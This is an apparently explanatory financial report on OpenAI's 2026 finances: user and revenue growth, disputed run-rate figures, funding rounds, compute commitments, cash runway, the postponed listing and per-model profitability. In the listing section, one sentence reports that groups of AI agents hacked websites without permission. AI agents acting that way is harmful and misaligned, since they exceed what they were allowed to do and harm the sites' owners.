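ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in early 2026, a record but short of the one billion OpenAI wanted by the end of 2025. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 allegedly caused the slowdown and that its "warmer" successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, revived growth. Altman wrote in an internal memo that ChatGPT was growing by 10% a month again.

OpenAI's target for 2030 is 2.75 billion weekly users, about a third of the world's population. If ChatGPT had kept growing 10% a month, it would have reached that number in about a year, so OpenAI must have expected much slower growth. An average of about 2% a month would be enough to meet the target.

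Most users pay nothing. Consumer subscriptions brought in roughly $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 60% of revenue. It would take 57 million people paying $20 a month for the Plus plan to bring in that much, and 57 million is about 6% of weekly users. The number of subscribers could be higher, because the Go plan costs $8 a month, or lower, because some people pay $100 or more a month for Pro.

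At the first quarter's rate, OpenAI earned about $15 a year in subscriptions per weekly user. To make $150 billion from 2.75 billion users, it would have to earn about $55 from each. The plan therefore needs three times as many users and more than three times as much revenue per user. Adding users makes it somewhat harder to raise revenue per user, because many people who haven't yet tried ChatGPT probably have less money to spend on it than those who already use it.

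OpenAI could earn more per user by raising prices, as its 2024 projections suggested, but so far it has kept Plus at $20 and added the cheaper Go plan.

Advertising brings in money from people who would never subscribe. Six months after the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's ad sales reached an annualized $1 billion, according to the Reuters report that Landymore cites. That is a little over $1 a year per weekly user, based on the number of users in early 2026. At that rate, 2.75 billion users would bring in about $3 billion a year. The ad business was too new in August for its sales to be a good guide to 2030, but revenue per user would have to grow many times over for ads to supply a large part of the $150 billion.

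Consumer revenue growth sped up in the summer of 2026. OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, according to people familiar with its finances quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an article for Axios. The article's figure for OpenAI's total revenue is disputed, but the dispute is about sales through partners and should have little effect on the figure for revenue from individual ChatGPT users.

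### Businesses and developers

Brockman announced that business customers accounted for most of OpenAI's revenue by early November 2026. Kitson (2026) names Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as a key driver in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. Brockman wants to combine Codex with ChatGPT in a single system that can carry out tasks on its own.

OpenAI's business sales recovered quickly. Brockman called the first half of the year difficult, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. OpenAI trailed Anthropic in selling to businesses, and Codex attracted limited attention. Business sales overtook consumer sales after OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work, a workplace product. Brockman said the enterprise business doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

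Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and by October Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had more than 40 million, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). These figures don't show how fast Codex itself grew, because the second includes ChatGPT for Work. OpenAI also made the Codex desktop app the new ChatGPT desktop app in July, which probably brought in many people who weren't looking for a programming tool.

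Brockman's claim fits the other evidence. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 70% during the third quarter. If business revenue exactly doubled in that time, it must have been more than 42.5% of the total at the end of June to exceed half by the end of September. That share is plausible, since consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of revenue early in the year. On these numbers, consumer revenue also grew by nearly half during the quarter, but business revenue grew faster.

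His "business customers" almost certainly include developers who pay for the API. The February plan listed developers separately and put 2025 revenue from ChatGPT Enterprise and other business products at $2 billion. Without developers, revenue from those products would have had to grow from $2 billion in 2025 to an annualized rate of about $25 billion in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI planned for business products and the API to bring in $117.5 billion in 2030, or 42% of its revenue. They already account for more than half of its revenue, and they would need to grow a little less than fivefold from their rate at the end of September to bring in that amount. Consumer revenue would have to grow at least sixfold to meet its 2030 target. The consumer target therefore looks harder to reach, even though ChatGPT still has far more users than the business products.

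### Hardware

In its February plan, OpenAI expected hardware and other new products to bring in $100 million in 2026, $1.5 billion in 2027 and $15 billion in 2030. It was developing several devices, including a smart speaker. The first could ship in spring 2027, so any 2026 revenue from this line would have to come from something other than a device. Hardware is already adding to OpenAI's costs, but it accounts for very little of the $105 billion of revenue the company expects for 2027.

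### Was annualized revenue $50 billion or $70 billion?

In autumn 2026, news outlets published two very different figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue in September. The larger one probably never measured what OpenAI itself was earning. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, traces how the figures came out.

| Reported | Annualized revenue | What it appears to count |
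|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | More than $40 billion | OpenAI's revenue plus a type of Azure revenue that it no longer received |
| 29 September | Nearly $70 billion | OpenAI's revenue with partners' sales counted in full |
| 8 October | Nearly $50 billion at the end of September | OpenAI's revenue, with only its own share of certain partner sales |
| 9 October | $70 billion or more by the end of December (forecast) | Not stated |

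The August figure was roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). But a person familiar with the calculation later told The Information that it included money OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to Azure customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, when the two companies changed their agreement, so the August figure was also somewhat too high.

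The difference between the September figures comes mainly from how a company counts sales through partners. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives an example from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record all $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI would report $80 of revenue. Each company ends up with $80, so the method does not change its profit or loss, but recording the full $100 makes a loss look smaller relative to revenue.

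Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Investors wanted a figure for OpenAI that they could compare with Anthropic's, and Mills's sources said the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to provide one. A source gave CNBC a similar explanation for the network's figure of $68 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. That source mentioned partnerships with companies like Nvidia, which is odd because the other accounts refer to sales through cloud providers.

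Sources disagree about who produced the $70 billion figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated it to investors at a separate event, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes it to the company. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, and a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information gave the most specific account, reporting that one investor made the estimate after Friar said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

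These explanations all come from unnamed people. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and, according to The Information, did not dispute the earlier figures. Even if an investor did the calculation, OpenAI seems to have let a flattering number circulate for more than a week while it was raising money.

The third-quarter results, which came out a month later, support the lower figure. OpenAI told investors that revenue for the quarter was $10 billion. If annualized revenue rose 70% at a steady pace, revenue for the quarter would be a little over $10 billion if the annualized figure ended at just under $50 billion, and almost $15 billion if it ended at $70 billion.

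For partner sales alone to explain the gap, partners would have to be selling at least $20 billion a year of OpenAI's products on top of what OpenAI recorded, which is possible but a lot. The investor may instead have mistakenly added Friar's 70% growth to the $40 billion reported in August, which gives exactly the $68 billion that CNBC published. This would count some of the growth twice, because the August figure already included the first half of the quarter. Nothing in the coverage confirms that the investor did this.

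A run rate is also a poor predictor of whether sales will last. Mills's September article calls the figure "annual recurring revenue", a term that suits subscriptions better than the API, because developers who pay per request can stop at any time.

### How fast revenue has to grow

OpenAI would have to triple its revenue in 2027 to reach the $105 billion that Dina reports for that year, after growth of about 3.5 times in 2025 and 2.7 times in 2026. That would add $70 billion in a year, compared with about $22 billion in 2026.

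The target looks less extreme when broken down by quarter. Revenue would reach it by growing an average of 30% a quarter from the third quarter's $10 billion. At that rate, revenue would be $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, then $16.9 billion, $22.0 billion, $28.6 billion and $37.1 billion in the four quarters of 2027, for a 2027 total of just under $105 billion. The table shows revenue at other growth rates, in billions of dollars.

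| Average growth per quarter | Revenue in 2027 | Revenue in the last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (as in the second quarter of 2026) | 73 | 23 |
| 25% | 90 | 31 |
| 30% | 105 | 37 |
| 49% (as in the third quarter of 2026) | 178 | 73 |

OpenAI has recently grown at about the required rate, averaging 32% a quarter over the last two reported quarters. The Straits Times reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier, which also works out at slightly under 32% a quarter. But the two-quarter average combines a poor quarter with an excellent one, and OpenAI would have to sustain that rate for five more quarters. In the fifth, its quarterly revenue would have to rise by about $8.6 billion, which is more than its total revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

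Revenue growth of 25% a quarter would be very fast for a company of OpenAI's size, but slightly slower than it needs. At that rate, OpenAI would miss its 2027 target by about $15 billion.

OpenAI's forecasts for the end of 2026 are hard to reconcile. In October it told investors that it expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by December. If the rate rose steadily from September's $50 billion to $70 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be nearly $16 billion, and revenue for the year would be about $38 billion. The forecast of $35 billion for the year leaves only $12.6 billion for the quarter, which is roughly what revenue would be if sales stayed at September's level.

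The $35 billion may be out of date, since it is close to the $36 billion that OpenAI projected in July, before its strong third quarter. Alternatively, the $70 billion might count partner sales differently, or growth might have slowed sharply in the autumn. Fourth-quarter results should show which explanation is right. If OpenAI does end the year at an annualized $70 billion, counted in its usual way, it would need to grow only about 19% a quarter during 2027 to reach $105 billion.

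### Computing capacity or competition

Whether OpenAI can grow that fast depends partly on what limits its sales. If customers want more than its computers can supply, new data centers should bring in revenue soon after they open. If customers are buying less because rivals are better or cheaper, OpenAI could pay for the data centers and then struggle to sell their capacity.

There is good evidence of a shortage of computing. OpenAI's last-minute purchases in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026 suggest that the shortage has lasted, and Epoch AI informally estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than capacity.

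But a shortage of computing does not explain OpenAI's year very well. In the second quarter, its revenue grew 18% while Anthropic's grew more than 140%. Businesses clearly wanted to buy AI, and many bought from Anthropic. 吕 attributes OpenAI's trouble to a weak position in the business market, not to a lack of computers. When OpenAI released better models and cut its prices, growth recovered within one quarter. New capacity may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because data centers take much longer than a quarter to build.

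The price cuts are evidence of competition too. A company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to cut the price of a model by 80%, as OpenAI did with Luna in July. It might do so if the model had become much cheaper to run, or if it wanted customers to stop using larger models for simple tasks, and both would ease a shortage. Still, cuts that deep are easier to explain as an attempt to win customers from Anthropic and others. Developers in particular can often switch by sending requests to a different company's API.

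ChatGPT's slower growth is a weaker argument against the plan. OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users, and The Decoder attributes this to an unpopular model rather than overloaded computers. But that was in 2025, and consumer revenue grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue can also grow quickly while the number of users grows slowly, if more of them subscribe or see ads.

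Competition therefore probably held OpenAI back more than capacity did in the first half of 2026. In 2027 both may limit it, because at lower prices it has to supply more computing for the same revenue. If its average price fell by half, tripling revenue would require customers to use its models six times as much.

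## How does OpenAI pay for its losses, and could the money run out?

OpenAI pays for its losses mainly by selling new shares. Since October 2024, investors have paid or promised it about $180 billion. Based on the latest forecasts, that money should last until about the start of 2029 if investors pay everything they promised. It would run out during 2028 if revenue in 2027 falls well short of the forecasts or if Amazon withholds the conditional part of its investment.

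### The funding rounds since 2024

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | What OpenAI received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank | Cash |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank and a group of other investors | Cash in stages, ending in December 2025 |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX | Nothing, because staff were selling their own shares |
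| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft and about two dozen others | Cash in stages, some of it conditional |
| November 2026 (still open) | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Not announced | At least $11 billion |

In 2025, SoftBank promised most of the $40 billion, but it could have paid much less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank made its last payment in December.

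OpenAI announced the $122 billion round as "committed capital", according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). This means investors had agreed to pay the money, but OpenAI had not necessarily received it. The three largest commitments, which OpenAI had announced in February, were $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. SoftBank planned to pay in three installments during 2026.

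Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. The Information reported at the time that the conditions might include going public by the end of 2026 or achieving artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027. If the report was right and Amazon has not changed the terms, the $35 billion, more than a quarter of the March round, is in doubt.

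Some of OpenAI's investors are also its suppliers. As part of their investment deals, OpenAI agreed to buy much more computing from Amazon and to use large amounts of Nvidia's hardware. In effect, OpenAI pays for some of its computing with shares. If Amazon invests $15 billion and OpenAI later spends $15 billion on Amazon's cloud, OpenAI has the computing, and Amazon has its money back and owns part of OpenAI.

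That money is less flexible than cash from an ordinary investor, since OpenAI can't easily use it for salaries or switch to a cheaper supplier. But computing is by far OpenAI's largest cost, so it would have spent most of the money on computing anyway. It makes sense to count these investments in full, once the investors have paid, when estimating how long the cash will last.

### Two figures for cash at the end of 2025

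OpenAI had about $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, according to 龙. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, put OpenAI's total assets at just over $50 billion, only about half of it in cash.

Both figures are probably right. Companies often keep spare money in short-term government bonds and similar securities, which their accounts list separately from cash. If OpenAI had about $25 billion in cash and $15 billion in securities, the total would be $40 billion.

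OpenAI's funding history also supports the larger figure. It had about $1 billion left before it received the $6.6 billion in October 2024, so it started 2025 with at most $7.6 billion. Adding the $40 billion it raised in 2025 and subtracting about $8 billion of cash burn gives just under $40 billion. If it had ended the year with only $25 billion, about $15 billion would be unaccounted for.

### What the computing totals count

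The press has reported at least five different totals for OpenAI's plans to buy computing, from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. The totals cover different periods, and some are spending plans while others are contracts.

| Total | Date | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Autumn 2025 | Eight years | Announced deals, including some outline agreements |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | OpenAI's public target for spending on computing |
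| $665 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | Planned spending on training and running models |
| About $665 billion | 31 March 2026 | The length of each contract | Purchase commitments, mostly for computing |
| $750 billion | September 2026 | To 2030 | Spending on computing |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | Spending on computing and infrastructure |

The $1.4 trillion included $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and a deal with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of computing, according to a letter to OpenAI from US Senator Elizabeth Warren. (Data centers are usually measured by the electricity they use, and one gigawatt can power as many as 750,000 American homes.) But the Nvidia deal was a letter of intent, which sets out what two companies hope to agree on, so adding it to signed contracts made OpenAI's obligations look firmer than they were.

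In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion by 2030. Stan notes that the company presented this as a more modest target. The cut was smaller than it looks, because $1.4 trillion over eight years averages $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over five years. The $856 billion in the July presentation is close to that, so OpenAI seems to have returned to roughly its original pace within five months.

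Stan warns that the increase from $600 billion to $856 billion may partly reflect a difference in definition, since only the $856 billion figure, presented in July, explicitly includes infrastructure. This could also explain why the headline of a September article co-written by 鲍 gave a figure of $750 billion, over $100 billion less than the July figure.

The $665 billion figures in the two rows measure different things. The February figure is what OpenAI planned to spend. According to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), the March figure comes from OpenAI's financial statements and covers what the company had agreed to buy. The match could be a coincidence, particularly since some of the contracts may run beyond 2030. If most of them end by then, OpenAI had already signed contracts for nearly all the computing in its February plan.

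OpenAI can plan for more computing without its cash burn rising as much, partly because partners provide financing and partly because it forecasts higher sales. From February to July, its revenue forecast for 2026 to 2030 rose by roughly $160 billion and its projected cash burn by $60 billion to $99 billion. Together, these increases would give it $220 billion to $260 billion more to spend, about as much as its computing plans grew. Customers would therefore have to pay for well over half of the extra computing.

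### How much of this is binding?

A purchase commitment doesn't count as debt until the supplier delivers something, so OpenAI could have $665 billion of commitments at the end of March but no debt, less than $750 million of lease liabilities and only $46 million of capital spending in the quarter. Dina points out that Salesforce, a software company, had more capital spending.

The leaked figures don't show how much of the $665 billion OpenAI could cancel, or what canceling would cost. That depends on the terms of each contract. A "take-or-pay" contract requires the customer to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Other contracts may let the customer delay a project, reduce its size or pay a fee to leave.

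OpenAI says it keeps its spending flexible. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals", meaning that it approves spending in stages as sales grow. The Nvidia agreement is some evidence for this. Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia chips, but the companies never finalized that plan, and Nvidia's $30 billion in the March round replaced it.

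The newest projects look harder for OpenAI to leave. In July 2026, Nvidia was negotiating to guarantee $250 billion of financing for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio that would cost more than $500 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. By August, Nvidia had agreed to spend up to $105 billion to support the first phase, and OpenAI had an agreement for roughly 8 gigawatts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

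A guarantee of this kind helps a developer borrow the money to build a data center, which the developer plans to repay from the rent. If lenders doubt that OpenAI will be able to pay rent for many years, they charge more or refuse to lend. Nvidia can reassure them by promising to cover some of the payments. Lenders are unlikely to accept a lease that OpenAI could cancel at any time, so the agreement probably binds OpenAI for a long time once the buildings are ready.

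Most of those payments, however, are some way off. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio, a tenth of OpenAI's planned capacity there, should open by 2028. The developer, SoftBank's SB Energy, is also building for OpenAI in Texas and reports a backlog of about $439 billion. It expects to count only about $1 billion of this as revenue within 24 months, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In its filing, SB Energy calls the backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions".

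These projects will therefore have little effect on whether OpenAI runs out of cash in 2027. They will matter much more from 2028, when the rent starts to come due. The Ohio agreement came after the end of March, so OpenAI's commitments are probably now well above $665 billion.

### The warning that cash would run out by mid-2027

In January 2026, the economic writer Sebastian Mallaby argued in the New York Times that OpenAI could run out of money within 18 months, or by about mid-2027. He expected AI to succeed, but doubted whether investors would keep funding OpenAI's heavy losses until it made a profit. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI with money from their older businesses, while OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors. It had already raised more than any private company before it, and Mallaby thought a richer company might absorb it.

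He thought a large gap would remain even if OpenAI abandoned some of its computing deals and paid for others with shares. Two months earlier, HSBC had also projected a shortfall, of $207 billion.

Mallaby's date was reasonable at the time. OpenAI entered 2026 with about $40 billion and expected to burn $17 billion that year and $35 billion in 2027. On those figures, it would have had $23 billion left at the end of 2026 and run out by about the end of August 2027. This calculation excludes any new funding, and Mallaby doubted that OpenAI could raise as much as it needed.

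The March funding round answered that doubt for now. Investors, mainly Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, promised OpenAI three times the cash it had at the start of the year. Mallaby's broader point still holds, because OpenAI needed that money to continue.

OpenAI also needed the money sooner than he expected. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, so its original $40 billion would have run out before the end of the year. It would presumably have spent less if the March round had failed. More cash let it sign more contracts and spend faster, so each new round keeps OpenAI funded for less time than the old burn forecasts would suggest.

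### How long the money lasts on the December figures

In September, 鲍 reported that OpenAI would use up the $122 billion in 2028 at the earliest if it kept burning cash at the same rate. The February forecast implies a similar date. Starting with $40 billion, adding $122 billion and subtracting burn of $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027 leaves $80 billion, slightly less than the $85 billion OpenAI then expected to burn in 2028.

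The December forecast changes the figures for the first two years to $45 billion and $40 billion. OpenAI has also received at least $11 billion from its latest funding round. The estimates in the table assume that it raises nothing more, spends evenly within each year and burns $85 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is from a February forecast, because no later forecast for that year alone has leaked. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

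| Assumptions | Cash at end of 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Cash at end of 2027 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors pay the full $122 billion | 128 | 40 | 88 | January 2029 |
| Amazon withholds $35 billion | 93 | 40 | 53 | August 2028 |
| Amazon withholds $35 billion, 2027 revenue is only $62 billion and OpenAI cuts its direct costs to match | 93 | 62 | 31 | May 2028 |
| The same, but OpenAI can't cut those costs | 93 | 83 | 10 | February 2028 |

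OpenAI now looks very unlikely to run out of money by the middle of 2027. It would burn about $65 billion between the start of 2026 and then. It began 2026 with $40 billion and has since received $11 billion, so it needs only $14 billion from the March round to last that long. Amazon's initial $15 billion would cover that.

The estimates for 2028 are much less certain, mainly because cash burn that year could be far from $85 billion. If it were $120 billion, the money in the second row would run out in June instead of August. Lower revenue in 2027 would probably also mean a higher burn in 2028, which would make the last two dates slightly earlier. But if OpenAI saw a shortfall coming, it would try to cut its research spending and renegotiate its contracts, and either would give it more time.

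OpenAI has to raise money well before its cash runs out. Suppliers that fear a customer will fail may demand payment in advance, which makes the shortage worse. American accounting rules also require a company to disclose any substantial doubt about whether it can pay its bills over the year after it issues its accounts. If the money were due to run out in August 2028, OpenAI would have to consider whether such doubt existed when it issued its accounts in early 2028, so it would be sensible to have new funding in place by the end of 2027.

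The July plan projects $278 billion of cash burn through 2030, which gives a rough idea of how much more OpenAI needs. Subtracting the $40 billion OpenAI started with, the $122 billion from March and the full $20 billion of the current round leaves $96 billion still needed, or $131 billion without Amazon's conditional money. If the $278 billion already subtracts a surplus in 2030, OpenAI would need even more before then.

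At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell about 8% to 10% of the company to raise that much. Existing owners could accept that dilution, so the harder problem is finding enough buyers at that price.

### The round that OpenAI is struggling to close

In September 2026, investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. When demand fell short, it lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and later gave investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times.

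*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says investors wired the first $11 billion on 6 November. Six days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) repeated a figure of $15 billion from CNBC. The Financial Times still reported $11 billion in December. The extra $4 billion may be money investors had promised but not yet paid. The $11 billion figure is better supported because Bloomberg's sources described a transfer and a source confirmed it to Reuters.

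One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". Faisal lists MGX, SoftBank, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz among the expected participants. OpenAI responded to the report by citing its growth, including 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom pay.

The missing $9 billion matters little for OpenAI's cash, since it would last less than six weeks at the burn rate forecast for 2028. The valuation matters more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) reports that Friar said in November that the new valuation was almost 50% higher than in the March round. If OpenAI can't raise $20 billion at that valuation, it will probably have to accept a lower one when it seeks another $100 billion.

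### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

A stock market listing is the most obvious way to raise that much. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document that American regulators review before a company sells shares to the public. It had reportedly planned to list in the autumn, but now plans to do so in the first half of 2027.

Altman told Fortune on 11 September, "Given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment to ..." Groups of AI agents had recently hacked websites without permission, and OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Altman argued that the company needed the freedom to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. That would be harder with public investors watching its share price every day.

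Some investors gave a different explanation. 鲍, citing the Financial Times, reports that there were also doubts that the market would reasonably value a company that keeps losing money. But Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, follows Altman in ruling out the markets as the cause.

The timing favors the investors' account. Ma notes that the New York Times reported in June, well before the interview, that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. A major consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares rose at first and then fell sharply. Dina (2026) also reported that month, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation.

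Safety may have been a real reason by September, when the incidents were recent and Altman was discussing a slowdown with other AI companies, but it was probably not the original one. Anthropic listed in November despite much the same public concern, which suggests that OpenAI could have done so too if it had been confident of the price.

The price is still a problem despite the delay. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improves quickly, according to Dina. Waiting gives OpenAI time to show whether revenue is tripling, but it will have less money left from its March round when it asks public investors for more.

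### Borrowing without a credit rating

OpenAI also plans to borrow to pay for some of its growth. Banks agreed in October 2024 to lend it up to $4 billion whenever it asked, but it had no debt outstanding at the end of March 2026.

None of the major rating agencies has given OpenAI a credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina. A rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many insurers and pension funds can buy few or no unrated bonds, so an unrated company has fewer potential lenders and has to offer them higher interest. A rating might not help much at first, since agencies look for steady profits and OpenAI has none.

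OpenAI also has little to offer lenders as security, because it rents most of its computers. This is one reason its partners have been borrowing instead, using OpenAI's contracts and sometimes Nvidia's backing to reassure lenders. OpenAI avoids the debt but pays for it indirectly, because developers have to charge enough rent to cover their interest.

Borrowing directly would also add to the losses. If OpenAI borrowed $50 billion at 10% interest, for example, it would pay $5 billion a year, an eighth of the cash it expects to burn in 2027. Unlike shareholders, who receive nothing until there are profits to share, lenders expect interest from the first year, even if revenue falls short.

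## Can a company with these losses become profitable?

An AI company can lose money every year and still have a sound business if each model earns more than it cost and the losses come from paying for larger successors. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both made this argument. It probably did not hold for OpenAI in 2025, when GPT-5 seems to have earned back less than half of its development cost before a newer model replaced it. But Anthropic made an operating profit in the spring of 2026, so a company can build the most advanced models and cover the cost for at least a quarter.

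### How every model can make money while the company loses it

Amodei explained the argument in August 2025 to John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. In his example, which Dubach repeats in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. The company also spends $1 billion in 2024 training the next model, so its accounts for that year show a loss of $800 million, although the only model it has sold so far has brought in twice what it cost to train.

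That example treats all revenue as profit. A fuller one first subtracts the cost of running the model. Suppose Tern, the invented company from earlier, trains one model a year, sells it for the next twelve months and then replaces it. Each model costs three times as much to train as the one before and earns a gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) of twice its training cost. Tern has no other costs. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

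| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Gross profit from selling it | 200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Profit on the model | 100 | 300 | 900 |

Tern's yearly accounts look much worse because each year it sells the old model while paying to train the new one.

| Year | Gross profit | Training bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
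| 2 | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| 3 | 600 | 900 | −300 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 2,700 | −900 |

The losses keep growing, but Tern could end them at any time by letting its training bill level off. If it spent $900 million again in the fourth year instead of $2.7 billion, it would make a profit of $900 million. Tern loses money whenever the multiple by which its training bill grows each year is larger than the multiple of its training cost that each model brings in. Here the bill triples each year, and each model brings in twice what it cost to train. If the bill only doubled each year, Tern would break even.

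The argument depends on how long each model sells. Suppose rivals release something better after four months and Tern's customers leave. Each model then earns a third as much and never earns back its cost. Leveling off would no longer make Tern profitable, because it would still lose $300 million in the fourth year.

Profitability also depends on how fast training costs grow compared with sales. Suppose each model costs five times as much to train as the last, while gross profit still triples. The table shows the profit or loss on each model in both cases, in millions of dollars.

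| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | +100 | +300 | +900 |
| Each model sells for four months | −33 | −100 | −300 |
| Training costs rise fivefold | +100 | +100 | −700 |

The last case is more dangerous for investors because the first two models make money. Tern can show a good record until it loses $700 million on a model that cost $2.5 billion.

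### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

OpenAI does not publish results for individual models. Sevilla and colleagues therefore counted all of OpenAI's sales while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. They estimated revenue for those four months at about $6 billion, based on reports of OpenAI's monthly sales in July and December.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that inference cost $4 billion, including inference for free users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or roughly 30% of revenue. Staff who ran the products cost another $1 billion, sales and marketing $500 million, and offices and administration $200 million. After those costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the result many times with different plausible costs, and the margin was between −30% and +10% in 90%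 of cases. This margin excludes the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

For the development cost, they counted OpenAI's research and development spending from the release of o3, its previous major model, in April to the release of GPT-5 in August. That came to about $5 billion, compared with the $2 billion of gross profit. Adding GPT-5.2 and its first three months of sales raised the gross profit to about $4 billion and the development cost to more than $7 billion.

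These numbers come from a March 2026 revision. The January original put the gross margin at about 50%, so articles that cite that figure are too optimistic.

The audited accounts for 2025, which leaked later, support the conclusion. They show $19.18 billion of research and development spending, rather than the estimated $15 billion, which would raise GPT-5's share to about $6.7 billion. They also show a higher gross margin of 43%, which would raise the gross profit to about $2.6 billion. With either set of figures, GPT-5 would have had to sell for ten or eleven months, rather than four, to pay for itself.

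A bigger uncertainty is which spending to count as the cost of GPT-5. Some of the spending from April to August went to later models, while work on earlier ones such as o1 helped produce GPT-5. If only the final training run counts, GPT-5 almost certainly made money, since OpenAI probably spent only about $1 billion on all its final runs in 2025. But nobody knows how to produce a model like GPT-5 without earlier experiments, so a calculation that leaves them out isn't much use to an investor.

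The estimate therefore describes OpenAI as a whole more than it describes one model, because it compares gross profit in one four-month period with research spending in the four months before. The audited accounts allow the same comparison over full years. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.57 billion, or 71 cents for every dollar it had spent on research and development in 2024. If revenue is $35 billion in 2026 and the gross margin stays at the first quarter's 39%, gross profit will again be 71 cents for every dollar of the previous year's research and development spending. At the 53% margin implied by earlier forecasts, it would be 97 cents, compared with two dollars for Tern's models.

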